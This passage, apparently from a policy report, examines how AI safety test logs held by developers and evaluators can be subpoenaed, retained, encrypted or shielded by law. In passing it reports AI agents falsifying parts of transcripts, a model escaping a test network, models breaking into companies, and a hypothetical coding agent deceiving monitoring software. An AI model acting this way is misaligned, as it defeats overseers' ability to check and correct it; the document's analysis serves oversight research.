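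The two developers received their demands in mid-October. Later that month, Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, without naming them. None of these reports shows that METR has received a demand.

The FTC could demand documents from METR without suspecting it of wrongdoing. METR does not operate for profit, so the FTC's consumer protection powers generally would not cover it, but the FTC's power to demand documents is wider.

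OpenAI has the transcripts, so the FTC doesn't need to get them from METR. METR's drafts would be more revealing, because investigators could compare them with the published report and see what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI received those drafts, so the FTC could get them from either organization. Only METR is likely to have its staff's private interview notes and internal emails about disputed redactions. Its staff could also testify about what they saw at OpenAI.

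Litigants may want the same material. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week as the FTC's demands, alleging breaches of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Either side in a lawsuit can usually subpoena documents from someone outside the case. Answering several such demands could take a small non-profit longer than the original investigation, and developers may hesitate to invite in an evaluator whose notes could end up in court.

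### Why a promise of secrecy gives way

A court order overrides Tern's non-disclosure agreement because a contract binds only those who sign it. If such agreements could block court orders, anyone could withhold evidence by signing one. If Tern's agreement lacks the usual exception for legally required disclosures, Tern might have to break either the contract or the law.

A stronger promise of confidentiality doesn't necessarily protect the data. Researchers working for Boston College recorded interviews with former members of Northern Ireland's paramilitary groups and promised to keep each recording secret until the speaker died. British authorities investigating a 1972 murder asked the US for some of the recordings under a legal assistance treaty, and American prosecutors subpoenaed the college in 2011. A federal appeals court upheld the demand in 2012, but the next year it cut the number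 of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11. British police could ask for METR's notes in the same way if they were investigating a crime.

Researchers have a better chance in civil cases. In 1998, while defending itself against an antitrust lawsuit, Microsoft subpoenaed the notes and recordings of two business professors who had interviewed employees of its rival Netscape under a non-disclosure agreement. The appeals court that later ruled against Boston College refused to enforce Microsoft's subpoena, partly because it feared people would stop talking to researchers and partly because Microsoft could question the employees itself. METR could similarly argue that a litigant should ask OpenAI for OpenAI's records. That argument would be weaker for METR's own notes, which nobody else has.

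A **notice clause** requires Tern to tell Larch promptly about a demand, unless the law forbids it. This gives Larch a chance to object, but little time. The recipient has at most 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand, and at most 14 days to send an objection to a document subpoena in a federal lawsuit. If Larch is a party to the lawsuit, its opponent must notify Larch before subpoenaing Tern, but the FTC has no such duty. The contract should require Tern to object at Larch's request and expense, because only the recipient can use the FTC's procedure, and Tern may otherwise have little reason to pay lawyers to protect another company's secrets.

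A **protective order** is a judge's order that limits who may see a document in a lawsuit and what they may do with it. The judge could let only outside lawyers and experts read the working attack in Larch's log, and require them to destroy their copies after the case. Unlike Tern's contract, the order would bind Larch's opponent, and the judge could punish a breach as contempt of court. But evidence used at trial usually becomes public unless the judge finds strong reasons to seal it. A protective order also doesn't reliably keep documents from prosecutors. In 1995 the federal appeals court that covers California held that a grand jury subpoena, which prosecutors use to gather evidence of crimes, overrides a protective order from a civil case.

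### Irregular and the division of records

Evaluators also hold records of their own mistakes. In tests like those that Anthropic ran in Irregular's environment, the developer typically has the transcript of the model's reasoning, while the environment's owner has the network logs, which include outgoing traffic. Investigators may need both to decide who was at fault.

Suppose Larch's model gets out of Tern's practice network and damages a stranger's computer. Tern's logs might show that the company had ignored a fault in the network for weeks. Larch's transcript might show that the model recognised it had left the test and carried on. The stranger could sue both companies, and each would want the other's records to shift the blame. Their non-disclosure agreement would not prevent them from seeking those records.

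Irregular's investigation may soon produce a second account of Anthropic's incidents, and a claimant's lawyer would look closely at any differences between the two accounts. Companies that face the same claim can often let their lawyers share privileged analysis without losing the privilege. This protection doesn't cover the logs themselves, and it generally doesn't stop either company from using the shared analysis if they later sue each other.

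LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state reporting laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence developers must keep. The contract between developer and evaluator has to fill that gap. It should settle who watches a test while it runs, who keeps which logs and for how long, and who warns anyone the model has harmed. Otherwise each company may assume that the other is watching the test and has kept the logs.

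### Mixpanel, a supplier with no safety role

OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse visits to the website where developers manage their access to its models. According to OpenAI's notice to customers, Mixpanel discovered on November 9, 2025 that an intruder had copied some of its data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25, and OpenAI told the public the next day. The data included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said the intruder had not obtained any conversations, passwords or payment details.

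A list like this could help someone steal safety data. Outside evaluators often test models through the same kind of account, so the list might show who at Tern works with Larch's models. A thief could then send that person a convincing fake message from Larch. The damage could be more direct if Larch used a similar analytics tool on the internal website where its staff read test logs. The tool might record page titles, and a title could reveal the name of an unreleased model and the danger Tern was testing it for.

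Larch may negotiate for weeks over Tern's access to one log and then accept an analytics company's standard terms without reading them. Those terms should at least set a deadline for reporting a breach, since OpenAI waited 16 days for Mixpanel to send it a copy of the stolen data. A supplier like Mixpanel can also receive a subpoena, and it knows too little about AI safety to tell which records are sensitive.

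### Proposed rules for auditors

Brundage and colleagues would replace one-off contracts with standard terms for auditors. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on particular systems. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all advanced AI.
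- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and covers the company as a whole. The leading developers should aim for it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** would give still more certainty, but they are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

METR's review had features of the first two levels. The researchers read raw transcripts and tested whether the set was complete, but they studied a single incident rather than OpenAI as a company.

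Deeper audits would give auditors access to a model's internals, details of its training, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. To protect the most sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it only to part of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Another option is to have an AI system summarise material that the auditors can't see, but METR found that its AI assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. METR's staff could go back to the transcript, which an auditor with only the summary couldn't do.

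The proposal would also protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial ties and by imposing a waiting period on moves between audit work and the industry. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. OpenAI's power to remove any non-public information from METR's report went well beyond correcting errors. People at METR and other organisations that might carry out such audits helped write the paper, so they have a stake in the idea, though they also know better than most where current access falls short.

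Legislators have started to require or regulate audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit, and California's legislature passed two further bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, in August 2026, as LaRoche notes. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct, while SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Enrolment and approval may help a developer choose a competent auditor, but they don't by themselves stop a court from ordering that auditor to hand over its papers.

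American courts are unlikely to create such a protection for auditors on their own. In *Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's working papers on the oil company Amerada Hess. The Supreme Court refused to protect the papers as it would a lawyer's, because a lawyer serves the client whereas an independent auditor also owes a duty to the public. Courts would probably rule the same way on an AI auditor that advertised its independence. Financial auditors of American public companies must keep their working papers for seven years. A similar rule for AI audits would let others check the auditor's work, but the papers could be subpoenaed throughout that period.

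### Security and independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators who worked inside a company every day could notice problems that an occasional visitor would miss, and the logs would not have to leave the company. But the evaluators would also write notes and emails for months, and a claimant could call them as witnesses to almost anything that happened there.

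Embedded evaluators would also depend on their host. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978, and normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. The plants can't send these inspectors away or edit their reports, because the inspectors are government employees with a legal right of access. An evaluator admitted under a voluntary pledge has neither protection unless the contract provides it.

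Developers are right that some material should stay in-house. Tern doesn't need its own copy of a working attack to report that Larch's model produced one, and a copy at Tern would give thieves a second target. Security is a much weaker reason to let Larch choose which logs Tern reads or what Tern may publish. OpenAI's first selection for METR left out most of the relevant activity. There is no evidence that this was deliberate, but a developer could do the same thing to mislead its evaluators.

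For a log as dangerous as Larch's, the best of the three arrangements is for the evaluator to work inside the developer's systems, with more power than METR had. Tern should draw its own sample from a complete index of the runs. Larch should be able to redact only specified kinds of information, such as working attacks and personal data, and an outside expert should settle disputes over redactions. Tern should also be free to say publicly that it disagrees with one.

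That still leaves Tern without the evidence after its visit. Before leaving, it could calculate a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents, so it would be little use to a thief, a rival or a foreign court. But if Larch later produced a version of the log without the engineer's note, "same as March, still not fixed", its hash would not match Tern's.

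## How much safety data should be kept, and can it be made unreadable to its holder?

A hash of the June log can reveal a later change, but only if somebody still has the log. If Larch deletes the log, no court, buyer or thief can get it from Larch, but no investigator can learn from it either. If Larch encrypts the log instead, only people with the key can read it.

### Recording less and sharing less

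Larch can practise data minimisation when it records a test, when it shares the record and when it decides how long to keep it. The two stray names in the June log served no purpose, and a filter could have removed them as the log was written.

The rest of an agent's log is harder to trim in advance. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose what a report on a compromised AI agent should cover. The list includes every message between the agent and its user, all of its written reasoning, the exact inputs and outputs of each tool, everything it read from or wrote to memory, and the chain of people and agents that gave it the task. The proposal is mainly for attacks on agents, but the paper suggests that the same list could suit incidents that agents cause, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

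The list also includes authentication tokens, which work like passwords. Anyone who stole the log while the tokens were valid might be able to log in as the agent. Larch could record a hash of each token instead, and investigators could still match it to other systems' records. Pustozerova and colleagues would record this much because the text an agent works from may exist only while the agent runs, so nobody can collect it afterwards. They accept that this conflicts with data minimisation and leave the balance to later research.

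Larch doesn't have to send everything it records. The paper separates the evidence a company logs from the information it discloses, and suggests different versions of a report for publication, for reproducing the incident and for a court case. Standard reports would use coded fields, filled in from a fixed list of categories, instead of narrative. VERIS, an existing scheme for describing security incidents, works this way.

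In a coded report, the engineer's note "same as March, still not fixed" might become "seen before: yes; repaired: no". Coded fields are good at keeping out secrets and personal data, since the form has no box for a working attack or a name. They do little to reduce the fear of liability, because these two answers would hurt Larch in court almost as much as the note. The form should include them anyway, because a regulator needs them. A restricted version should also have room for some free text, because its designers can't foresee every kind of incident.

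Larch could also send the AI Office a summary and keep the raw log in California, which would avoid creating copies in Brussels and with the Office's host. But summaries can mislead, as METR's researchers found when an AI assistant played down an agent's malicious conduct. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript, but they can do this only if somebody has kept the transcript. Larch should therefore send a hash of the log with the summary and let officials read the original on request.

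A duty to report can attract attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a company solely to make it disclose confidential information in the resulting incident report. Short, coded reports would make such attacks less rewarding.

### Illustration: one report and five possible developers

Removing a company's name from a report protects the company only if other companies also fit the remaining description. This will be a problem for California's anonymised yearly report.

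Suppose only five developers could have filed a certain report: Larch, Alder, Birch, Hazel and Rowan. A state publishes the month, the type of model and the category of incident. A reader who follows the industry could narrow the list like this.

| Fact the state publishes | Developers that still fit | Why others drop out | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five | | 20% |
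| Month: March 2027 | Larch, Alder, Rowan | Birch and Hazel had publicly paused their agents | 33% |
| Model type: coding agent | Larch, Alder | Rowan doesn't make one | 50% |
| Category: deceived monitoring software | Larch | Alder has said that people, not software, watch its agents | 100% |

None of the three facts identifies Larch by itself. If the state published the year instead of the month, and "language model" instead of "coding agent", more developers would fit the description. But engineers at other companies would no longer learn that coding agents were deceiving their monitors. Pustozerova and colleagues describe the same trade-off when they say that categories should be detailed enough to distinguish incidents but broad enough for several reports to fall into each.

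Five developers file too few reports for this to work well. Suppose they file 20 a year in total, on a form with 12 months, four model types and six categories, which makes 288 combinations. If the reports were spread evenly, each would have only about a 6 percent chance of sharing its combination with another. Recording quarters instead of months, with two model types and three categories, cuts the combinations to 24 and raises the chance to about 55 percent, though the matching report might come from the same company.

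Statistical noise doesn't solve the problem either. Differential privacy adds random amounts to published figures so that readers can't tell whether any one report is included. The noise hardly matters to a count of 5,000, but it can make a count of two meaningless. But if the published total is exact, four of the five developers could add up their own incidents, subtract them from the total and learn how many the fifth had reported.

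Other concentrated industries would face the same difficulty. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) recommends mandatory AI incident reports with anonymised data for Indian telecoms, where four operators serve nearly all mobile customers. European aviation rules require de-identification, but aviation has far more companies, which makes a reporter harder to identify. In AI, removing names can protect an engineer or a hacked organisation reasonably well, but it can't reliably protect the developer.

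### Illustration: the chance of a demand

Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance of a legal demand covering a particular log, independent of other years. The 10 percent is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate of the real rate.

The chance that no one demands the log is 0.9 over one year and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, over five. If Larch keeps the log for five years, the chance of at least one demand is therefore about 41 percent. That chance falls to about 5 percent if Larch deletes the log after six months, and to about 0.9 percent (1 − 0.9^(30/365)) if Larch deletes it after 30 days.

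These figures apply to a single log. Larch creates new logs every day, so under either policy it has the same 41 percent chance of receiving at least one demand within five years. But with 30-day deletion, it would have only about a sixtieth as much to hand over.

Each additional custodian raises the chance that someone will receive a demand for the data. If Tern also kept a copy for five years and faced an independent 10 percent chance of a demand each year, the chance that at least one of the two custodians received a demand would be about 65 percent.

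In practice, demands are unevenly spread because they tend to follow incidents. A routine log may never be demanded, but the log of a test that damaged a stranger's computer almost certainly will be. A developer must stop deleting such logs once it expects a dispute, so short retention is least likely to help with the logs it most wants to keep private.

### The case for keeping evidence

Developers often discover incidents late. Under a strict 30-day deletion rule, OpenAI would have destroyed its log of the Medicare incident before anyone knew to look for it. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it had kept old test runs. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Google has also disclosed that its Gemini model broke into three companies during tests in May.

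An organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered may have no records left. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue says that records of outgoing connections to AI services are often the first to disappear. Some companies take three days to discover that they can't find their logs or never stored them. Wityak's firm sells help with such incidents, and she was discussing employees' unapproved use of AI tools, but organisations entered by an agent could have the same problem. By the time OpenAI told the Australian agencies, some of their logs might already have expired, and the developer may then have the only detailed record.

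Despite the "forensic gap" that LaRoche sees in the state laws, several laws and codes do set retention periods. None of them fully covers a test log whose importance nobody has noticed:

- **California's SB 53** lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, but makes them keep the unredacted information for five years. This doesn't cover logs that were never part of such a document.
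- **New York's RAISE Act**, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the test, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and LaRoche's description suggests that this duty did not survive.
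- **The EU's AI Act** will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises an agent gradually may remain unnoticed for longer than that.
- **The EU's code of practice** asks developers of the most capable models to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. But that duty helps only after the developer has recognised the incident.

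A sensible schedule would base how long logs are kept on what the model could have done. Larch could delete logs of runs in which the model had no route to an outside system after a few months, keep logs of runs with such a route for at least a year, and keep anything connected with an incident until the time limit for lawsuits has passed. It should adopt the schedule before any dispute and have software apply it, because a judge will be suspicious of a manager who starts deleting logs by hand.

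### Deletion against legal hold: the ChatGPT logs

A legal hold overrides a deletion schedule. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses irreplaceable electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it.

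The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in late 2023, which led to a long dispute over ChatGPT conversations. In January 2025 OpenAI opposed the newspaper's request for a preservation order, arguing that the request was disproportionate and conflicted with its retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Those policies included deleting unsaved chats after 30 days. On May 13 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats marked for deletion. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26 (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*).

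According to *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025), OpenAI also objected that the order conflicted with the GDPR. The two sides eventually agreed to end the duty to keep new logs, and *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 10.9.25 Order* (2025) ended it as of September 26, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain.

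Gülen's headline confuses this order with a separate one to hand over logs. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Stein rejected that alternative and upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). The news organisations wanted experts to measure, among other things, how often ChatGPT falsely attributed statements to them, and calculating that rate also requires the conversations in which it didn't.

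Wang rejected OpenAI's privacy objection partly because of the company's own "exhaustive de-identification" of the sample and partly because of existing court orders, according to Law360. Removing the two names from Larch's log would weaken Larch's privacy objection in the same way, and most test logs contain no users' conversations anyway.

On July 9, 2026, the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). According to a Russian news report, they also claimed that the data OpenAI handed over was unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*). In August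 it denied breaching the preservation order and opposed sanctions that could stop it from using the 20 million conversations in its defence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of November 2, the main copyright dispute was still awaiting a ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

OpenAI probably can't reduce its exposure over the 2026 incidents by deleting old test logs now. The FTC and California are investigating it and eight states have sued it, so it presumably has to preserve much of the 50 petabytes it is searching.

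### Keys that the host doesn't have

If Larch has to keep a log, it can at least encrypt it with a customer-held key, which the host never receives. An American warrant or a Canadian production order to the host would then yield an encrypted file and details such as its size and when Larch opened it.

Buyers should check what a host means by a customer's "own" key. In many products the customer controls the key but the host's system stores it, and the host may be able to use the key if a court orders it to. A key that stays on the customer's own equipment gives much stronger protection.

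A court with power over Larch can order it to decrypt the log. Unlike an individual, an American company can't refuse on the grounds that the contents might incriminate it. British police can also require the holder of a key to decrypt data, and refusing is a crime.

Larch could split the key into three parts, any two of which would open the file, then keep one part and give the others to Tern and an independent trustee. Larch could not then read its stored copy alone, and neither could a thief who broke into only one of the three. But a judge could order Larch to ask for another part, and would probably expect Larch to get it if its contract entitled it to one.

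Encryption also makes deletion easier. Copies of a log may survive in backups for months, but Larch can make them all unreadable at once by destroying every copy of the key. Doing so during a legal hold would count as destroying evidence.

### Secure enclaves

A host's computer normally has to decrypt the log before searching or scoring it, and the host could then read it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data encrypted in the computer's memory too, in a protected area called a secure enclave. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended developing such features for AI chips so that outsiders could check developers' claims.

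Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to make a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
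3. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results. This is called attestation.
4. Before sending any data, users compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected. They also send a random number for the signed answer to include, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.

According to Trask and colleagues, a host therefore can't read the data or secretly change the program unless it colludes with the chip's manufacturer. They consider that acceptable if the user believes the two companies have too little reason to collude. But Google, Microsoft, Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so one government could send orders to both the host and the manufacturer, whatever their incentives. It is unclear whether American law would let it force a manufacturer to break its own product's protections. In a similar case in 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple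 write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but it found another way in before the courts settled whether Apple had to comply.

The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the host has.

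### Two tests of enclaves for AI evaluation

An enclave can also hide two organisations' data from each other. Once Larch and Tern had both approved the program that would use the data, Larch could put in its model and Tern could put in its test questions, and neither would see what the other had put in.

OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the privacy software PySyft, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the steps. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server holding its real asset and a fake version with the same structure. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the fakes, and both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The real assets were then sent through an encrypted channel to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the evaluation, sent the results to the researcher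 and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent most of the time agreeing on what to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

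For the "real" assets, the pilot used GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's secret questions. The pilot therefore showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and carry it out. It couldn't show that either would trust an enclave with a real secret, as OpenMined later conceded in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

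Google took that step in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that the public cannot download. AVERI, which works on AI auditing, tested it on biological weapons, cyberattacks and other subjects, using unpublished questions that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined says that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the questions or the answers.

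The protection was less complete than the design, which let both sides hide parts of their code if those parts used only approved functions that couldn't send data out. Meeting this condition would have taken Google too much engineering, so nobody could check all of the code in this way, and AVERI accepted the risk. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild all of the enclave's software to confirm its hashes. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and both signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators still had to trust it a great deal. Trask and colleagues disclose these problems, although many of them work for Google. They add that larger models will need clusters of enclaves, and the earlier pilot's team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information.

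An enclave also changes who has the log. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff graded the model's answers and Google never saw them. A subpoena for the answers would have had to go to AVERI, and Google would have depended on AVERI to report any alarming behavior by the model. Larch and Tern could have the enclave release only a score and delete everything else, so that neither of them held the log, but then nobody could investigate a surprising result.

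### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Larch combines its log, *m*, with a long random number, *r*, and sends the AI Office the hash C = H(*r*, *m*). The Office can't work out the log from C, and Larch can't later produce a different log that has the same hash.

The random number is essential for short records. If Larch sent a plain hash of a coded report with only 288 possible versions, anyone could hash all 288 and see which one matched.

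Larch can also commit to each line separately. It could then show a court the engineer's note and prove that the note belonged to the original log, without revealing the working attack. The method proves only that nothing has changed since the commitment. OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts before METR's researchers saw them, and a commitment made after the falsification would have preserved the false versions. Larch should therefore commit to each line as the system writes it, using software that the agent can't alter.

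A commitment doesn't protect the log from a court, which can order Larch to hand over both *m* and *r*. If Larch has deleted the log, C may even help show that it once existed.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball differ. The friend holds one in each hand, hides them, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red. Computers can do something similar using a single file as the proof instead of repeated questions.

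Larch could use such a proof to show that the log behind C contains no connection to an outside system. The parties would first have to define "connection" precisely enough for a computer to check. The proof would also not cover dangers that nobody thought to ask about, which are often what an investigator is looking for.

Proving a simple count is practical, but proving that a particular large model produced an answer takes a lot of computation. zkLLM, a system that University of Waterloo researchers published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and an agent may run its model thousands of times in one task. Larch would also have to keep a readable log to make the proof, so a court could still order Larch to hand it over.

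| Method | What it hides, and from whom | Who can still read the data | What a court could still compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-held key | The file, from the host | Larch | Decryption by Larch; the scrambled file from the host |
| Secure enclave | Data in use, from the host; each side's inputs, from the other | Each side, for its own inputs; whoever receives the results | The inputs and results, from whoever has them |
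| Commitment | The log, from whoever receives C | Larch | The log and the random number |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except whether the statement is true, from the person checking it | Larch | The log |
| Deletion | The log, from everyone | Nobody, if no copies remain | Testimony about the log; penalties if a legal hold applied |

### When privacy technology helps a company avoid scrutiny

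*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) warns that companies can use technologies presented as protecting privacy to avoid regulation. It builds on a 2003 analysis by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued that the developers of file-sharing networks had designed their software to reduce their exposure to copyright law. An AI developer could likewise set up its tests so that the logs disappear inside an enclave, and then truthfully tell a judge that it has nothing to produce.

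Customer-held keys don't raise the same concern, because a court with power over Larch can still get the log. They stop a foreign authority from bypassing Larch and getting it from Larch's host. An enclave that releases only a score keeps the log from everyone, including anyone the model has harmed. Regulators could reasonably encourage customer-held keys but forbid score-only enclaves for any test in which a model might reach an outside system.

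## Which legal structures could shield reports from compelled disclosure?

Only a law can protect a log from a court that can order Larch to decrypt it. A few industries have such laws, which give pilots, hospitals and companies hit by cyberattacks some assurance about how officials and courts will use their reports of what went wrong. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the three American state laws on advanced models gives AI developers a comparable privilege.

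Most of these protections cover the report but not the evidence behind it, which investigators can still obtain. They also apply only in the country that grants them, so companies and governments worried about foreign demands have tried other arrangements, such as trustees abroad and treaties that bar local police from entering a building.

### Pilots and airlines

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration explains that it pays for the system but NASA runs it. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can therefore report the mistake to an agency that has no power to suspend her licence or otherwise punish her.

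NASA's staff read each report, telephone the pilot who filed it if they have questions, and send back the part of the form that has her name on it. They also remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a subpoena arrives years later, NASA no longer knows who she is, so she doesn't have to rely on its lawyers to resist it.

The FAA can't use her report to discipline her. If it learns of the mistake in another way, such as from radar records, it can still find that she broke the rules. But according to NASA, it will waive the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and doesn't reveal that she is unfit to fly, she had no violation in the previous five years, and she reported promptly, normally within ten days. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and under an FAA circular, NASA sends them to accident investigators or the Justice Department with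 the names attached.

EU Regulation 376/2014 makes many aviation reports compulsory. A pilot generally has 72 hours to report a serious occurrence to her employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Authorities must keep names out of their databases and may not use the reports to assign blame or liability. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Each country must arrange in advance how its aviation authority and prosecutors will cooperate if a criminal case arises.

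A reporting system like NASA's could accept a report from the Larch engineer who wrote "same as March, still not fixed". This would protect the engineer but do little for Larch, because a litigant could still demand the log containing the same words.

### Hospitals

American law protects hospitals as well as their staff. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can analyse a medical error and send the analysis to a patient safety organisation, a specialist body that studies such reports and advises hospitals. According to the US health department's page *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality*, the Act is meant to encourage the reporting and analysis of medical errors.

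The analysis becomes "patient safety work product", which no federal, state or local authority can obtain by subpoena (Justia, *Privilege and confidentiality protections*, 2020). A patient suing the hospital can't obtain it or use it as evidence either. The protection generally continues when the hospital shares the document with someone else (U.S. Code, 2010).

Prosecutors can get the document only if a judge first reads it in private and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime that they can't reasonably get elsewhere. Once disclosed in a criminal case, the document is no longer confidential but remains privileged, so the patient still can't use it in a lawsuit.

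The privilege doesn't cover original medical records, even if copies go to a patient safety organisation. Larch's log is equivalent to a medical record, so under a similar law for AI, Larch could protect its engineers' later analysis of the June test but would still have to produce the log.

### Cyber threats and cyber incidents

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) covers information that helps people defend computers. A company can share "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a software flaw or a method of attack, with the government and other companies. According to the text published by govinfo, federal agencies must withhold these indicators from the public. Agencies may use them only for listed purposes, mainly to improve cybersecurity, prevent serious harm and prosecute certain crimes. Regulators can't use them to take action against a company's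 lawful activities, and competitors can exchange them without breaking antitrust law. Companies are also immune from lawsuits over sharing them.

Larch could use CISA 2015 to send the government the working attack in its log, after removing the two stray names. The model's score and the engineer's note don't describe a threat, so the law probably wouldn't cover them. The law also doesn't keep a document out of a lawsuit, though sharing a privileged document under it doesn't waive the privilege.

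Companies can't be sure that the law will be in force when they need it. Congress set it to expire in September 2025, let it lapse that autumn and again in early 2026, and then extended it to September 30, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The legal note *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the extension was retroactive to the original expiry date. But a company that shared an indicator during a lapse couldn't know at the time whether Congress would restore the protection.

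The latest extension of the cyber information-sharing law runs only to December 11, 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a blog post, still gave that date on November 23. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech. Industry groups told Congress that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse that companies and agencies use to find and fix software flaws in response to AI.

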